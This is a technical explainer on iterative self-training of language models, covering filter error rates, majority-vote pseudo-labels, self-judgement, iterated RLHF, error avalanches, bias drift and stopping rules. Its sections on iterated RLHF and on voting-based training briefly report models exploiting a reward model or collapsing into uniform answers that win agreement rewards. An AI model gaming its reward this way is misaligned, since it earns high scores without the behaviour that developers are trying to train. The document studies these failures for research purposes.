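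For example, a model that is right 40% of the time has odds of 2 to 3. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the odds triple in every round, and the correct share rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. If a and b are equal, the share never changes. If b is larger than a, errors grow from round to round. A stricter filter with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 would also triple the odds in every round, but it would leave a third as much training data.

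Online reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled GRPO with a checker that makes both kinds of mistake. If w is the share of wrong answers to a query, it changes over time at the rate

−η · (a − b) / σ · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. The sign of a − b decides whether errors shrink or grow, and a noisier checker only slows the change. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on validation problems rose when a was larger than b and fell when it was smaller.

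### Errors that the filter keeps missing

The calculation for the filtered loop makes three simplifying assumptions. It assumes the new model reproduces the accepted mix exactly, including on queries it has not seen. It treats all queries as equally hard, but easy queries supply most of the accepted samples, so the training set can look cleaner while accuracy on hard queries barely changes. It also keeps a and b constant. This is the least realistic assumption, because each round removes the errors the filter catches and leaves the ones it misses.

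Suppose the filter again accepts 90% of correct samples and 30% of wrong ones in the first round. This time, a quarter of the wrong samples contain a kind of error that the filter rarely detects. It accepts 90% of those samples but only 10% of the other wrong ones.

| Wrong samples | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass 30% of the time | 40% | 67% | 86% | 95% | 100% |
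| A quarter pass 90% of the time, the rest 10% | 40% | 67% | 72% | 73% | 73% |

The two filters look identical in the first round, so a developer who measures a and b only at the start would expect 95% accuracy after three rounds but might get 73%.

Sound reasoning nearly always passes an answer check, while unsound reasoning passes with probability b, the chance that it still reaches the right answer. Each round should therefore multiply the odds of sound reasoning by about 1/b. If unsound reasoning does no better than chance, that factor is five on five-option questions and two on true-or-false questions. As the model overfits to the training queries, b rises toward 1 on those queries and the improvement stops.

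### How majority voting gets stuck

When the filter is a majority vote, a and b differ from query to query. For example, on 100 queries with two possible answers each, a model might be right 70% of the time on 60 queries and 30% of the time on the other 40, for an average accuracy of 54%. The developer draws many samples per query, treats the more common answer as the right one, and trains the model on the samples that give that answer.

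The majority vote is right on 60 of the 100 queries and wrong on the other 40. A model that fits the accepted samples gives the majority answer every time, so accuracy rises to 60% and stays there. On the 40 queries, the model goes from being right three times in ten to always being wrong. Across all first-round samples, the filter accepts 78% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones, so it appears useful. In the second round, every sample agrees with the majority for its query, so the filter accepts them all, including the wrong ones.

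Drawing more samples makes the vote more stable but doesn't correct a wrong majority. With five samples per query, the vote is right 84% of the time on each of the 60 queries and 16% of the time on each of the 40. With 15 samples, it is right 95% and 5% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for questions with two answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They add that a developer generally cannot identify the wrong majorities without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks as reliable as a decisive right one.

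When a query has many possible answers, the vote can pick the right one even if most of the model's answers are wrong. If a model solves a numerical problem 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong numbers, each wrong number gets only 7% of the votes and the right answer wins. The vote fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

When two answers start with almost equal probability, chance determines early in training which one wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models with majority-vote rewards on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as settled when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions settled, and none later switched to another answer.

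In the simplest version of their theory, the answer in second place wins with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

g / (s · √η),

where g is the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, s measures the noise in the votes, and η is the size of a training step. Smaller steps therefore make it more likely that the initial leader wins. That is useful when the leader is right, and harmful when it is wrong.

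### Majority voting in training runs

Real training runs have done both better and worse than the two-answer example predicts. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with online reinforcement learning. In each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and every solution that agreed with the majority earned a reward. For comparison, they repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers. They tested the models on three sets of competition problems.

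On two of the three training sets, training on voted answers worked about as well as training on true answers. The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy there peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained on true answers, and then collapsed. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Its reward jumped at the same time because its answers now agreed with each other almost perfectly.

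The two-answer example predicts a plateau rather than a collapse because it treats each query separately. A real model uses the same weights for every query, so it can learn one behavior that produces agreement on all of them.

Overfitting to the training queries cannot explain this collapse. At 16 problems per step, 600 steps use at most 9,600 problems, so accuracy peaked before the model had completed one pass over DAPO. Giving every round new queries would not have prevented the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 problems of one competition, accuracy leveled off without collapsing. They suggest that on a small set the votes soon become unanimous and the model has nothing left to learn, while with a steady supply of new problems it keeps being rewarded for more agreement.

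Two changes made training more stable. The first was to label every problem once, by majority vote of the original model's answers, and then keep the labels fixed. This gave similar accuracy to continual voting, and the labels could not get worse as the model changed. The second was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, which let the model improve over three passes without collapsing. The easy problems could be identified without reference answers, by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed most often.

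Voting may work well partly because mistakes on different queries partly cancel. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the weight updates that votes and true answers produce from the same samples. Each update combines many queries, and at ordinary batch sizes a query's own samples account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that query. In five models, correct labels pushed the weights in a shared direction, while wrong labels pushed them in largely unrelated ones. In one model's first batch, the votes were wrong on 76 queries, but they estimate that the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of those queries. A loop can therefore correct some of the errors that the two-answer example treats as permanent.

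The mistakes cancel only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, the update kept its direction. At a flip rate of 30%, a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, so the expected update shrinks to a − b, or 40% of its normal size. When they flipped the same share by a rule that marked long correct answers as wrong and short wrong answers as right, the update lost its direction. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, and when a loop returns to the same queries until the errors on them add up.

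That last prediction suggests using new queries, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' explanation suggests using a small, fixed set. Neither is based on a direct comparison of new and reused queries. Cancellation also has limits, since the model that Wilson and colleagues trained on true answers still performed better in the end than the one trained on votes.

The share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). GRPO can magnify the damage because it divides by the spread of rewards in each group. If a share f of the answers agrees with the majority, each of them gets an advantage of

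√((1 − f) / f),

which is 1.7 when only a quarter agree and 0.3 when 90% do. The least certain labels therefore have the strongest effect on each answer they reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving no positive reward unless one answer has a large share of the votes and a clear lead.

This rule does not catch a majority that is confident but wrong, and correcting that error takes a true label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), adding true labels to carefully chosen queries where the vote was wrong substantially reduced collapse. However, the experiment used the known answers to find those queries, and a developer without the answers would have to guess which queries to label.

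### Training without a correctness filter

Without a filter, a and b are both 1, and the formula predicts no change. In practice, models tend to get slightly worse, because each one learns imperfectly from a finite sample of the previous model's text.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, measured this with OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the latest model generated a billion tokens and was then trained on them. It started each text either from an empty prompt or from a few tokens of the original training data. The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge, reading and commonsense reasoning.

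| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, empty prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, empty prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse, although the term often suggests unusable output and the loss here was only one or two points. Each new batch of a billion tokens also replaced the previous one, and the accumulation results suggest that keeping earlier data would slow the decline.

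They also tried a filter based on *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. The 7B model generated three billion tokens and was trained, in separate runs, on the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, so the best filter only matched the original model. The formula predicts this result for a filter that has little to do with correctness. A false sentence can have low perplexity if it fits what the model has already learned.

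To check whether the training settings had caused the decline, they trained the original models on a billion tokens from the text that OLMo-2's developers had used in the next stage of training. This raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the decline came mainly from the generated text. The variety of that text, measured by the similarity between texts, had no consistent relationship with the scores. GPT-4o, however, increasingly preferred the original text, choosing it over the 7B model's text in 86% of comparisons after one round with empty prompts and in 98% after three.

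The study's evidence supports the conclusion that training on unselected text does not improve these models. The study goes further and concludes that successful self-improvement depends on outside intelligence that people build into the process, but it did not test filters that check answers or models that judge their own work.

### When the model judges its own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the benefit of filtering a model's samples by its own judgement the *generation-verification gap*. It is the accuracy of the samples after filtering minus their accuracy before it. With rates a and b, the gap is

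p(1 − p)(a − b) / (p · a + (1 − p) · b).

In the opening example, the gap is 27 percentage points in the first round. It measures only the filter's effect, before any training, so it excludes gains from learning the expected answer format. Those gains are why two of the models were more accurate after the first round than the filter alone would explain.

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about its own answers and then marked them as right or wrong. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in small and large models. With a simpler check, where the 7B model scored each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gap almost vanished after one round.

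A gap close to zero can mean that few errors remain or that the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The second explanation seems to matter here, because pass@k rose over the rounds for small k but fell for large k. The model was therefore losing correct answers that it had found only occasionally. Song and colleagues suspect that it could not recognize these rare answers as correct and settled on wrong ones, as in the 40 queries of the voting example.

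The connection with voting is closest in the *sharpening* theory, in which a model rewards the answers that it already considers most probable. Huang and colleagues analyze a version that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. If p(y|x) is the original probability of an answer and β is the strength of the limit, the best new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

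p(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the voting example, a 70% chance of the right answer becomes 84%, and a 30% chance becomes 16%. If the new model judges its own answers in the same way, the chances become 97% and 3%. Average accuracy rises from 54% to 57% and then 59%, approaching the same 60% limit as voting. More rounds make the model more confident in its preferred answers, whether or not they are right.

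The size of the gap depends on the task. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2 models with up to 72 billion parameters had gaps of less than one point, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can rarely tell whether an answer is right. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. The smaller models gained almost nothing, apparently because they could not check solutions reliably.

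Improvement can also make checking harder. When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and used a stronger model to write the answers, the gap shrank because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to detect. Using a stronger judge increased the gap, as did combining different checks in most cases. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap was 5.3 points with one check, 2.8 points with another, and 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both.

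### Learned rewards that improve with the model

Gulcehre and colleagues suggested retraining the reward model between rounds but did not test it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this in a simulation.

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Wolf and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. In each of four rounds:

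1. The latest model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The simulated person chose the better response in each pair.
3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, learned from these choices.
4. The language model, with 410 million parameters, trained for 6,000 steps to maximize the smaller model's score.

In the first round, the language model eventually exploited the small reward model, and its score from the simulated person fell below zero once it had moved far from its starting point. In later rounds, the reward model's scores agreed more closely with the simulated person's, which improved. The new choices gave the reward model examples of responses it had been overrating. In the filter arithmetic, this lowers b where the language model is now making its mistakes. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation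 remained after the fourth.

The results depended heavily on how the loop used data from earlier rounds. Training the reward model on all the choices collected so far worked best. Using only the newest choices, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but was still much better than stopping after one round. Keeping all the choices is a form of accumulation that uses the old data to train the filter (the reward model) instead of the language model.

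Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's model, the model exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had received new data. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights led to gradual recovery, except in the runs with the worst exploitation. This is stronger evidence for restarting from the original model than the ReST-EM comparison, because most of the methods had eight runs each. However, the experiments used small models and a simulated judge, and they do not show how a loop behaves with a fixed reward model.

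### Error avalanches on harder queries

Errors can also grow because the queries get harder. Developers often have answers only to easy queries. To get the model to answer hard ones, they train it in each round on its own answers to queries slightly harder than those it already answers well.

A simple calculation shows when this goes wrong. Let e be a small share of wrong answers in the training data. Suppose that the next model makes c times as many mistakes and that the harder queries add a further share d. A filter first reduces the old errors by a factor of about b/a, so the next share is

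c · (b/a) · e + d.

With c = 1.5, d = 1% and no filter, an initial error rate of 1% grows to 2.5%, 4.8%, 8.1% and 13.2% over the next four rounds. With the filter from the opening example, which divides the odds of an error by three, the error rate levels off at 2%. Errors stay small only if c · (b/a) is less than 1.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) observed errors both shrinking and growing from round to round. They trained small models, most with 14 million parameters, on arithmetic, copying and mazes. For addition with the digits written in reverse order, they started with two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each round, the model solved 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, and they added its answers to the training set without checking them. The model eventually solved 100-digit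 sums with almost perfect accuracy.

Reverse addition suits this method because the model can compute each digit from a few nearby ones and a carry. The same method failed on addition in the normal order, multiplication and mazes. Small errors in one round's answers led to more errors on the next round's longer problems, until accuracy collapsed. Lee and colleagues call this an *error avalanche*.

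Simple filters prevented errors from growing from round to round. Most wrong answers were too short because the model had left out digits or steps, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. With this filter, a model that started with 10-digit sums in the normal order stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

On multiplication, they also trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed were correct. Without a filter, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems reached only 13.7% after seven rounds. With both filters, the models eventually multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

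This voting worked better than the two-answer example suggests, partly because two models are unlikely to make the same mistake in a long calculation. Separately trained models also have partly different weaknesses. Five samples from one model would give less protection, since they would all share its systematic errors.

In the mazes, a valid path must move only between connected points and end at the goal. Checking the moves was much more effective than checking only the endpoint. A path can reach the goal through an impossible move, just as a rationale can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

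Lee and colleagues tested how many errors a loop can tolerate by adding wrong answers to the reverse-addition data after round 5 or round 20 and continuing for five more rounds. The models tolerated errors up to a certain share and failed beyond it. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more damage than random numbers. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors do more harm when they follow a common rule. Models also tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five, perhaps because they had seen many more correct examples by then.

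The models memorized their own mistakes. When a model's training data included its own wrong answers to 19-digit problems, its accuracy on those problems fell further as the rounds continued. It could still go on to solve longer problems, apparently by treating the wrong answers as exceptions. With the total amount of training held constant, a weak model got worse when it trained on a larger variety of its own answers, because it saw more different mistakes.

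### Traits that the filter does not check

The filter arithmetic applies to any trait of a response, not only to correctness. If a trait doesn't affect whether a response passes the filter, how often it appears should change only through chance and imperfect learning. If it affects the pass rate even slightly, the effect compounds over rounds. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses rely on a stereotype, and that these pass 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The formula gives them a 41% share after ten rounds.

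*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures bias in models trained repeatedly on generated text. In one test, a model identifies people's occupations from short biographies, and the gap is the difference in how well it does for men and women in the same profession. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 with repeated training on human-written text, but reached between 14 and 20 with generated text, depending on how the model produced the text. It generally widened before the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen much, so a developer who tracks only general ability could miss the change.

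*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's initial biases. The proof assumes that the model learns from examples in its prompt approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes, so it applies only loosely to fine-tuning. An answer check would not reliably stop this drift, because a biased response can still contain the right answer. It also would not reliably stop drift in safety behavior, such as refusing a dangerous request, because a filter for mathematics or code doesn't test that behavior.

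## Measuring the result and deciding when to stop

The share of samples that pass the filter usually rises from round to round. This can happen because the model is learning to solve problems, memorizing the answers, or learning to exploit the filter. To tell these apart, a developer needs to take several measurements after every round and compare them with the same measurements of the original model.

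### What to record in each round

Before the first round, the developer should set aside a validation set of queries for checking every round and a test set for measuring the final model once. The loop should never train on either set.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on queries already used in training | How well the model fits those queries, whether by reasoning or by memory |
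| Accuracy on training queries not yet used | Improvement on new queries, although each round's queries differ |
| Accuracy on the validation set | Improvement on new queries, measured on the same ones every round |
| Accuracy on related tasks | Gains or losses in other skills |
| Pass@k for small and large k | Whether the model solves more problems or only solves the same ones more reliably |
| Different correct solutions per query | Loss of rarer methods |
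| Share of accepted rationales with flaws, judged by a person | Mistakes that the filter misses |

A score on 500 validation queries is noisy, but counting the queries whose results changed gives a more precise comparison between rounds. Suppose the new model solves 40 queries that the previous one missed, and misses 25 that the previous one solved. The net gain is 15 queries, or 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of 500 queries, the standard error would be about twice as large. The 25 lost queries are also worth reading, because they may have something in common.

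Pass@k is comparable between rounds only if the temperature and the number of samples stay the same. It also means little for large k when answers are easy to guess, as on multiple-choice questions.

Whoever checks the rationales by hand should see them shuffled across rounds, without knowing which round each came from. With 100 rationales per round, an increase in flawed rationales from 10% to 20% is about twice its standard error, but with 50 per round it could easily be chance.

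Measuring performance on related tasks takes more than one test. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) found that gains from online reinforcement learning on programming problems did not carry over from the training distribution to harder problems or to problems in other languages. Singh and colleagues also gave their large ReST-EM model the 2023 Hungarian high school final exam in mathematics and marked its work by hand with the examiners' rubric. It scored higher than every model in their comparison except GPT-4. A recent exam is less likely to be in the training data, and the rubric covers the working as well as the answer. However, they compared the result with published scores for other models, so it does not show how much the self-training loop contributed.

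Different measures can also peak in different rounds. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes a model that learns to rewrite formal proofs. The model's score for dependencies peaked in the second round, and its scores for length and modularity peaked in the third, so the developers chose a separate version of the model for each measure. A developer who can release only one model has to decide beforehand which measure matters most.

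### More accurate but less varied

ReST-EM improved PaLM 2-L's majority-vote accuracy and its pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. The pass@k gain was usually largest at k = 1. By these measures, the loop made the model more reliable without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion. They ran five rounds of training with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on four datasets. The first round fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In every later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per query, and the researchers checked them against the known answers. They compared fine-tuning on the correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and wrong answers, and alternating between the two. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy after the first round and in its best round with each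 method. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks.

| Test | Round 1 | Best with fine-tuning | Best with DPO | Best with alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Accuracy generally leveled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Wu, Li and Liu then took the test problems that a later Mistral-7B model solved and the first-round model did not, and had the first-round model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce. Guessing could explain this result on CommonsenseQA, but less easily on MATH or MBPP.

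The variety of answers fell in every setting tested. Variety was measured by the share of unique word sequences, the similarity in meaning between answers, and, for mathematics, the share of unique equations. It fell among correct answers as well as wrong ones.

They also tested the models trained on GSM8K on harder algebra problems from MATH. Repeated fine-tuning and alternation reduced accuracy there. DPO increased it, but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems, which they define as

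(accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1.

They interpret the wider gap as improvement on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the ratio alone can't establish that. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on level 1 and stays at 10% on level 5, the ratio grows from 0.80 to 0.83 even though accuracy hasn't fallen at either level. A developer should therefore also record the accuracy at each level.

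The drop in accuracy on harder problems may depend on model size. When Wu, Li and Liu repeated the alternating method with Llama 2 70B, accuracy on the MATH problems improved as the model trained on GSM8K, though variety still fell.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues compared their final model only with the original PaLM 2, which could hide losses after the first round. Wu, Li and Liu compared later rounds with a model that had already learned from human solutions. The studies also measured different things, and a model can write more uniform solutions while still solving as many problems.

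Later work has found that pass@k can stay flat or fall. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had Gemma 3 4B judge its own answers to logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over three rounds of DPO. They report that this kind of training left pass@32 largely unchanged, which suggests that the model mainly became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), pass@k rose for small k but fell slightly for large k.

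Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed a self-training loop for 15 rounds, long enough for every measure to decline. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the filter compared its answers with the correct ones. The table is based on eight solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
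| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Pass@8 peaked in the same round as pass@1, so it gave no early warning. The number of different correct solutions fell one round earlier, but by too little to act on. Simpler signals (the randomness of the model's token choices, the spread of its rewards and two measures of varied wording) did worse, fluctuating with no clear sign of the decline. Variety helps explain a fall in accuracy, but these results do not support using it to predict one.

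### Choosing the best round

If a developer tests every round and reports the highest score, the result is partly luck. If five equally good models have independent errors in their scores, the highest score will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 36%, this comes to 2.5 percentage points. The inflation is smaller when every model answers the same problems, because the scores then share much of their error.

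Wu, Li and Liu chose the best round by test accuracy. This choice matters little for an 11-point gain on GSM8K. But on MBPP, which has 500 test problems, Mistral-7B gained 0.6 to 1.8 points, and luck could account for the whole gain.

Choosing the best settings has the same effect. In the puzzle experiment, the model judged each answer several times, and Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for how often those judgements had to agree. Averaged over all four thresholds, the score barely rose, from 42.2% in the second round to 42.4% in the third. The best threshold showed a larger gain, from 43.3% to 44.1%.

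The remedy is to choose the round and settings using the validation set, then run the chosen model once on the test set. The chosen round's validation score will also be slightly too high, so the test score is the one to report.

### Denoising against forgetting

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) gives an exact explanation, for linear regression, of why a self-training loop would improve for a few rounds and then get worse.

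The first model learns from n examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². In each later round, the developer draws n new examples, labels them with the latest model's predictions, and fits a new model to those labels. The developer doesn't filter the labels or add new true ones.

Each example has p input numbers, and p is larger than n, the number of examples. The examples therefore can't determine all the weights, and the new model keeps only the part of the old model that they cover. (If n were at least p, the new model would copy the old one exactly.) Noise in the first model's weights is spread over all directions, so each transfer removes much of it. The true signal survives better if it lies in a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because the examples then cover most of it, but each transfer still removes a little.

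In the simplest case, the inputs vary s times as much in one direction as in any other, and the true weights lie entirely in that direction, with squared length r². Let τ = p/n − 1, and count the first model as round 0. When p and n are large, the expected squared error after round t is the sum of two parts. The first is the lost signal,

Bₜ = r²s · (1 − (s / (s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹)²,

which grows in every round. The second is the random error,

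Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ / (1 + τ) + τr² · s²ᵗ⁺¹ / (s + τ)²ᵗ⁺²,

which starts at V₀ = σ²/τ + τr²s / (s + τ)² and eventually shrinks to zero. Its last term is new error from each round's random choice of examples.

The table applies these formulas to a case with twice as many inputs as examples (τ = 1), s = 25, r² = 1 and σ² = 4.

| Round | Lost signal | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
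| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The best model comes from round 3. With less noise in the original labels, the best round comes earlier. It is round 2 when σ² = 1, and the first model is best when σ² = 0.1.

Wu, Yang and Sun also give a way to find the best round without a validation set, which they call *iterated generalized cross-validation*. Let eᵢ(t) be the original noisy label of example i minus the prediction of the model from round t. When the fit has no added penalty on large weights, the estimated error is the average over the original examples of

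[ eᵢ(t) + Mₜ · eᵢ(0) ]².

The first model was fitted to these labels, so its errors on them are misleadingly small. The multiplier Mₜ, which the developer can calculate from the inputs, corrects for this. As the amount of data grows, the estimate approaches the true error plus σ². Since σ² is the same in every round, the developer can keep the round with the lowest estimate.

This theory applies only loosely to a filtered language-model loop. Wu, Yang and Sun say it still needs to be extended to filtered labels and reused data, and a typical loop has both. An answer file also supplies outside information in every round, so a language model can gain signal, while the regression model could only lose it. The formula for Mₜ depends on the linear model, so a developer can't use it for a language model. The later conference version, *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, gives the procedure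 a narrower name and treats it as a special case of self-training.

The same general pattern appeared outside regression, in an image classifier trained on partly wrong labels. At a moderate noise level the classifier improved and then got worse, and with more noise it improved for longer. The closest equivalent among language models is probably a loop that trains on majority votes or the model's own judgements, where the labels are noisy and nothing corrects them later. For a loop with reliable answers, the theory gives a reason to expect a best round but cannot predict which one.

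### Stopping rules

No fixed number of rounds works everywhere. Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds with the same model and dataset. All six improved, leveled off and then declined, with test scores peaking between rounds 4 and 9. Results also depend on the model's starting accuracy. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) reports experiments on problem sets that the starting model solved 6% to 78% of the time. Accuracy fell over the rounds on very easy sets, and it became unstable and sometimes collapsed on very hard ones.

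Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a model from their six runs:

| Rule | Average round chosen | Average accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last round | 15 | 39.0% |
| Stop after two rounds without a better held-out score, and keep the best | 7.7 | 47.0% |
| Stop when new batches add little information | 6.3 | 46.3% |
| Keep the round with the best test score | 7.7 | 47.2% |

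The last rule uses the test answers, so it is only a point of comparison, not a method developers should use. The held-out rule scored within 0.14 points of it, and both scored about 8 points higher than running to the end. These scores aren't comparable with the paper's main results. The evaluations must have differed, because the same model scores 68.0% on MATH before any training in the main results. The rules can still be compared with each other because all four choose from the same runs.

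The information rule needs no held-out answers. After each round, the developer trains a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and solutions. The developer then measures how unpredictable the next round's text is to the small model, and subtracts the same measure for the text it was trained on:

Cₜ = (average unpredictability of batch t) − (average unpredictability of batch t − 1).

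A Cₜ near zero means that the new batch closely resembles the old one. The loop stops when Cₜ stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. In all six runs, Cₜ first dropped below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Calculating Cₜ added about 2% to the compute used in a round. The rule stopped the loop about three rounds sooner than the held-out rule, which needs two rounds after the best one to identify it.

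The rule can fail because a batch can be new without being correct. A filter that starts to accept a new kind of mistake would raise Cₜ and keep the loop running. The rule can also react late. When Wang and colleagues switched a loop from mathematics to programming, the warning came two rounds after the peak unless they first retrained the small model on programming. If a developer has held-out answers, the validation score is a better guide, and Cₜ can serve as a second signal.

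Checking only at the end of a round can miss a collapse within it. In one of Lin's runs, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin then trained in ten consecutive stages of up to 20 steps. Each stage started from the previous stage's best version and stopped three steps after the point where the previous stage had peaked. The final pass@1 averaged 22.2% with this stopping rule and 11.8% without it. With GRPO, however, pass@1 was lower with the rule (17.0%) than without it (20.7%), because one of the three runs collapsed in its last stage.

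Lin trained the models with online reinforcement learning, which can change a model faster than fine-tuning on a fixed batch. Saving several checkpoints in each round and testing them all on the validation set is still an easy precaution.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. A developer has 6,000 training queries but uses the same 3,000 in every round, and each round continues training the latest model. The validation set has 1,000 queries. After every round, a person reads 100 correct solutions to training queries and 100 to validation queries.

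| Measurement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training queries | 40% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 85% |
| Accuracy on validation queries | 40% | 50% | 54% | 52% | 49% |
| Train-test gap | 0 | 8 | 14 | 25 | 36 |
| Pass@32 on validation queries | 80% | 82% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Accuracy on a related task | 35% | 39% | 40% | 38% | 36% |
| Flawed solutions, training queries | 5% | 6% | 8% | 17% | 29% |
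| Flawed solutions, validation queries | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

The loop gained 14 points on new queries and then lost 5. A developer who compared only the start with round 4 would see a 9-point gain and miss the later drop. The drop from 54% to 52% could be chance, but the further drop to 49% and the falling pass@32 make a real decline likely.

The flawed solutions increase mainly on the training queries, which suggests that the model is memorizing answers, not that the filter is generally weak. The model has probably been overfitting to these queries from round 3 onward. The lower pass@32 means that it has also lost some ability to solve new problems.

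The developer should go back to the round-2 model, discard the batches from rounds 3 and 4, and repeat round 3 with the 3,000 unused queries, keeping the number of samples, retained solutions and training steps the same. The original round 3 used the old queries and serves as the comparison, so only one new run is needed.

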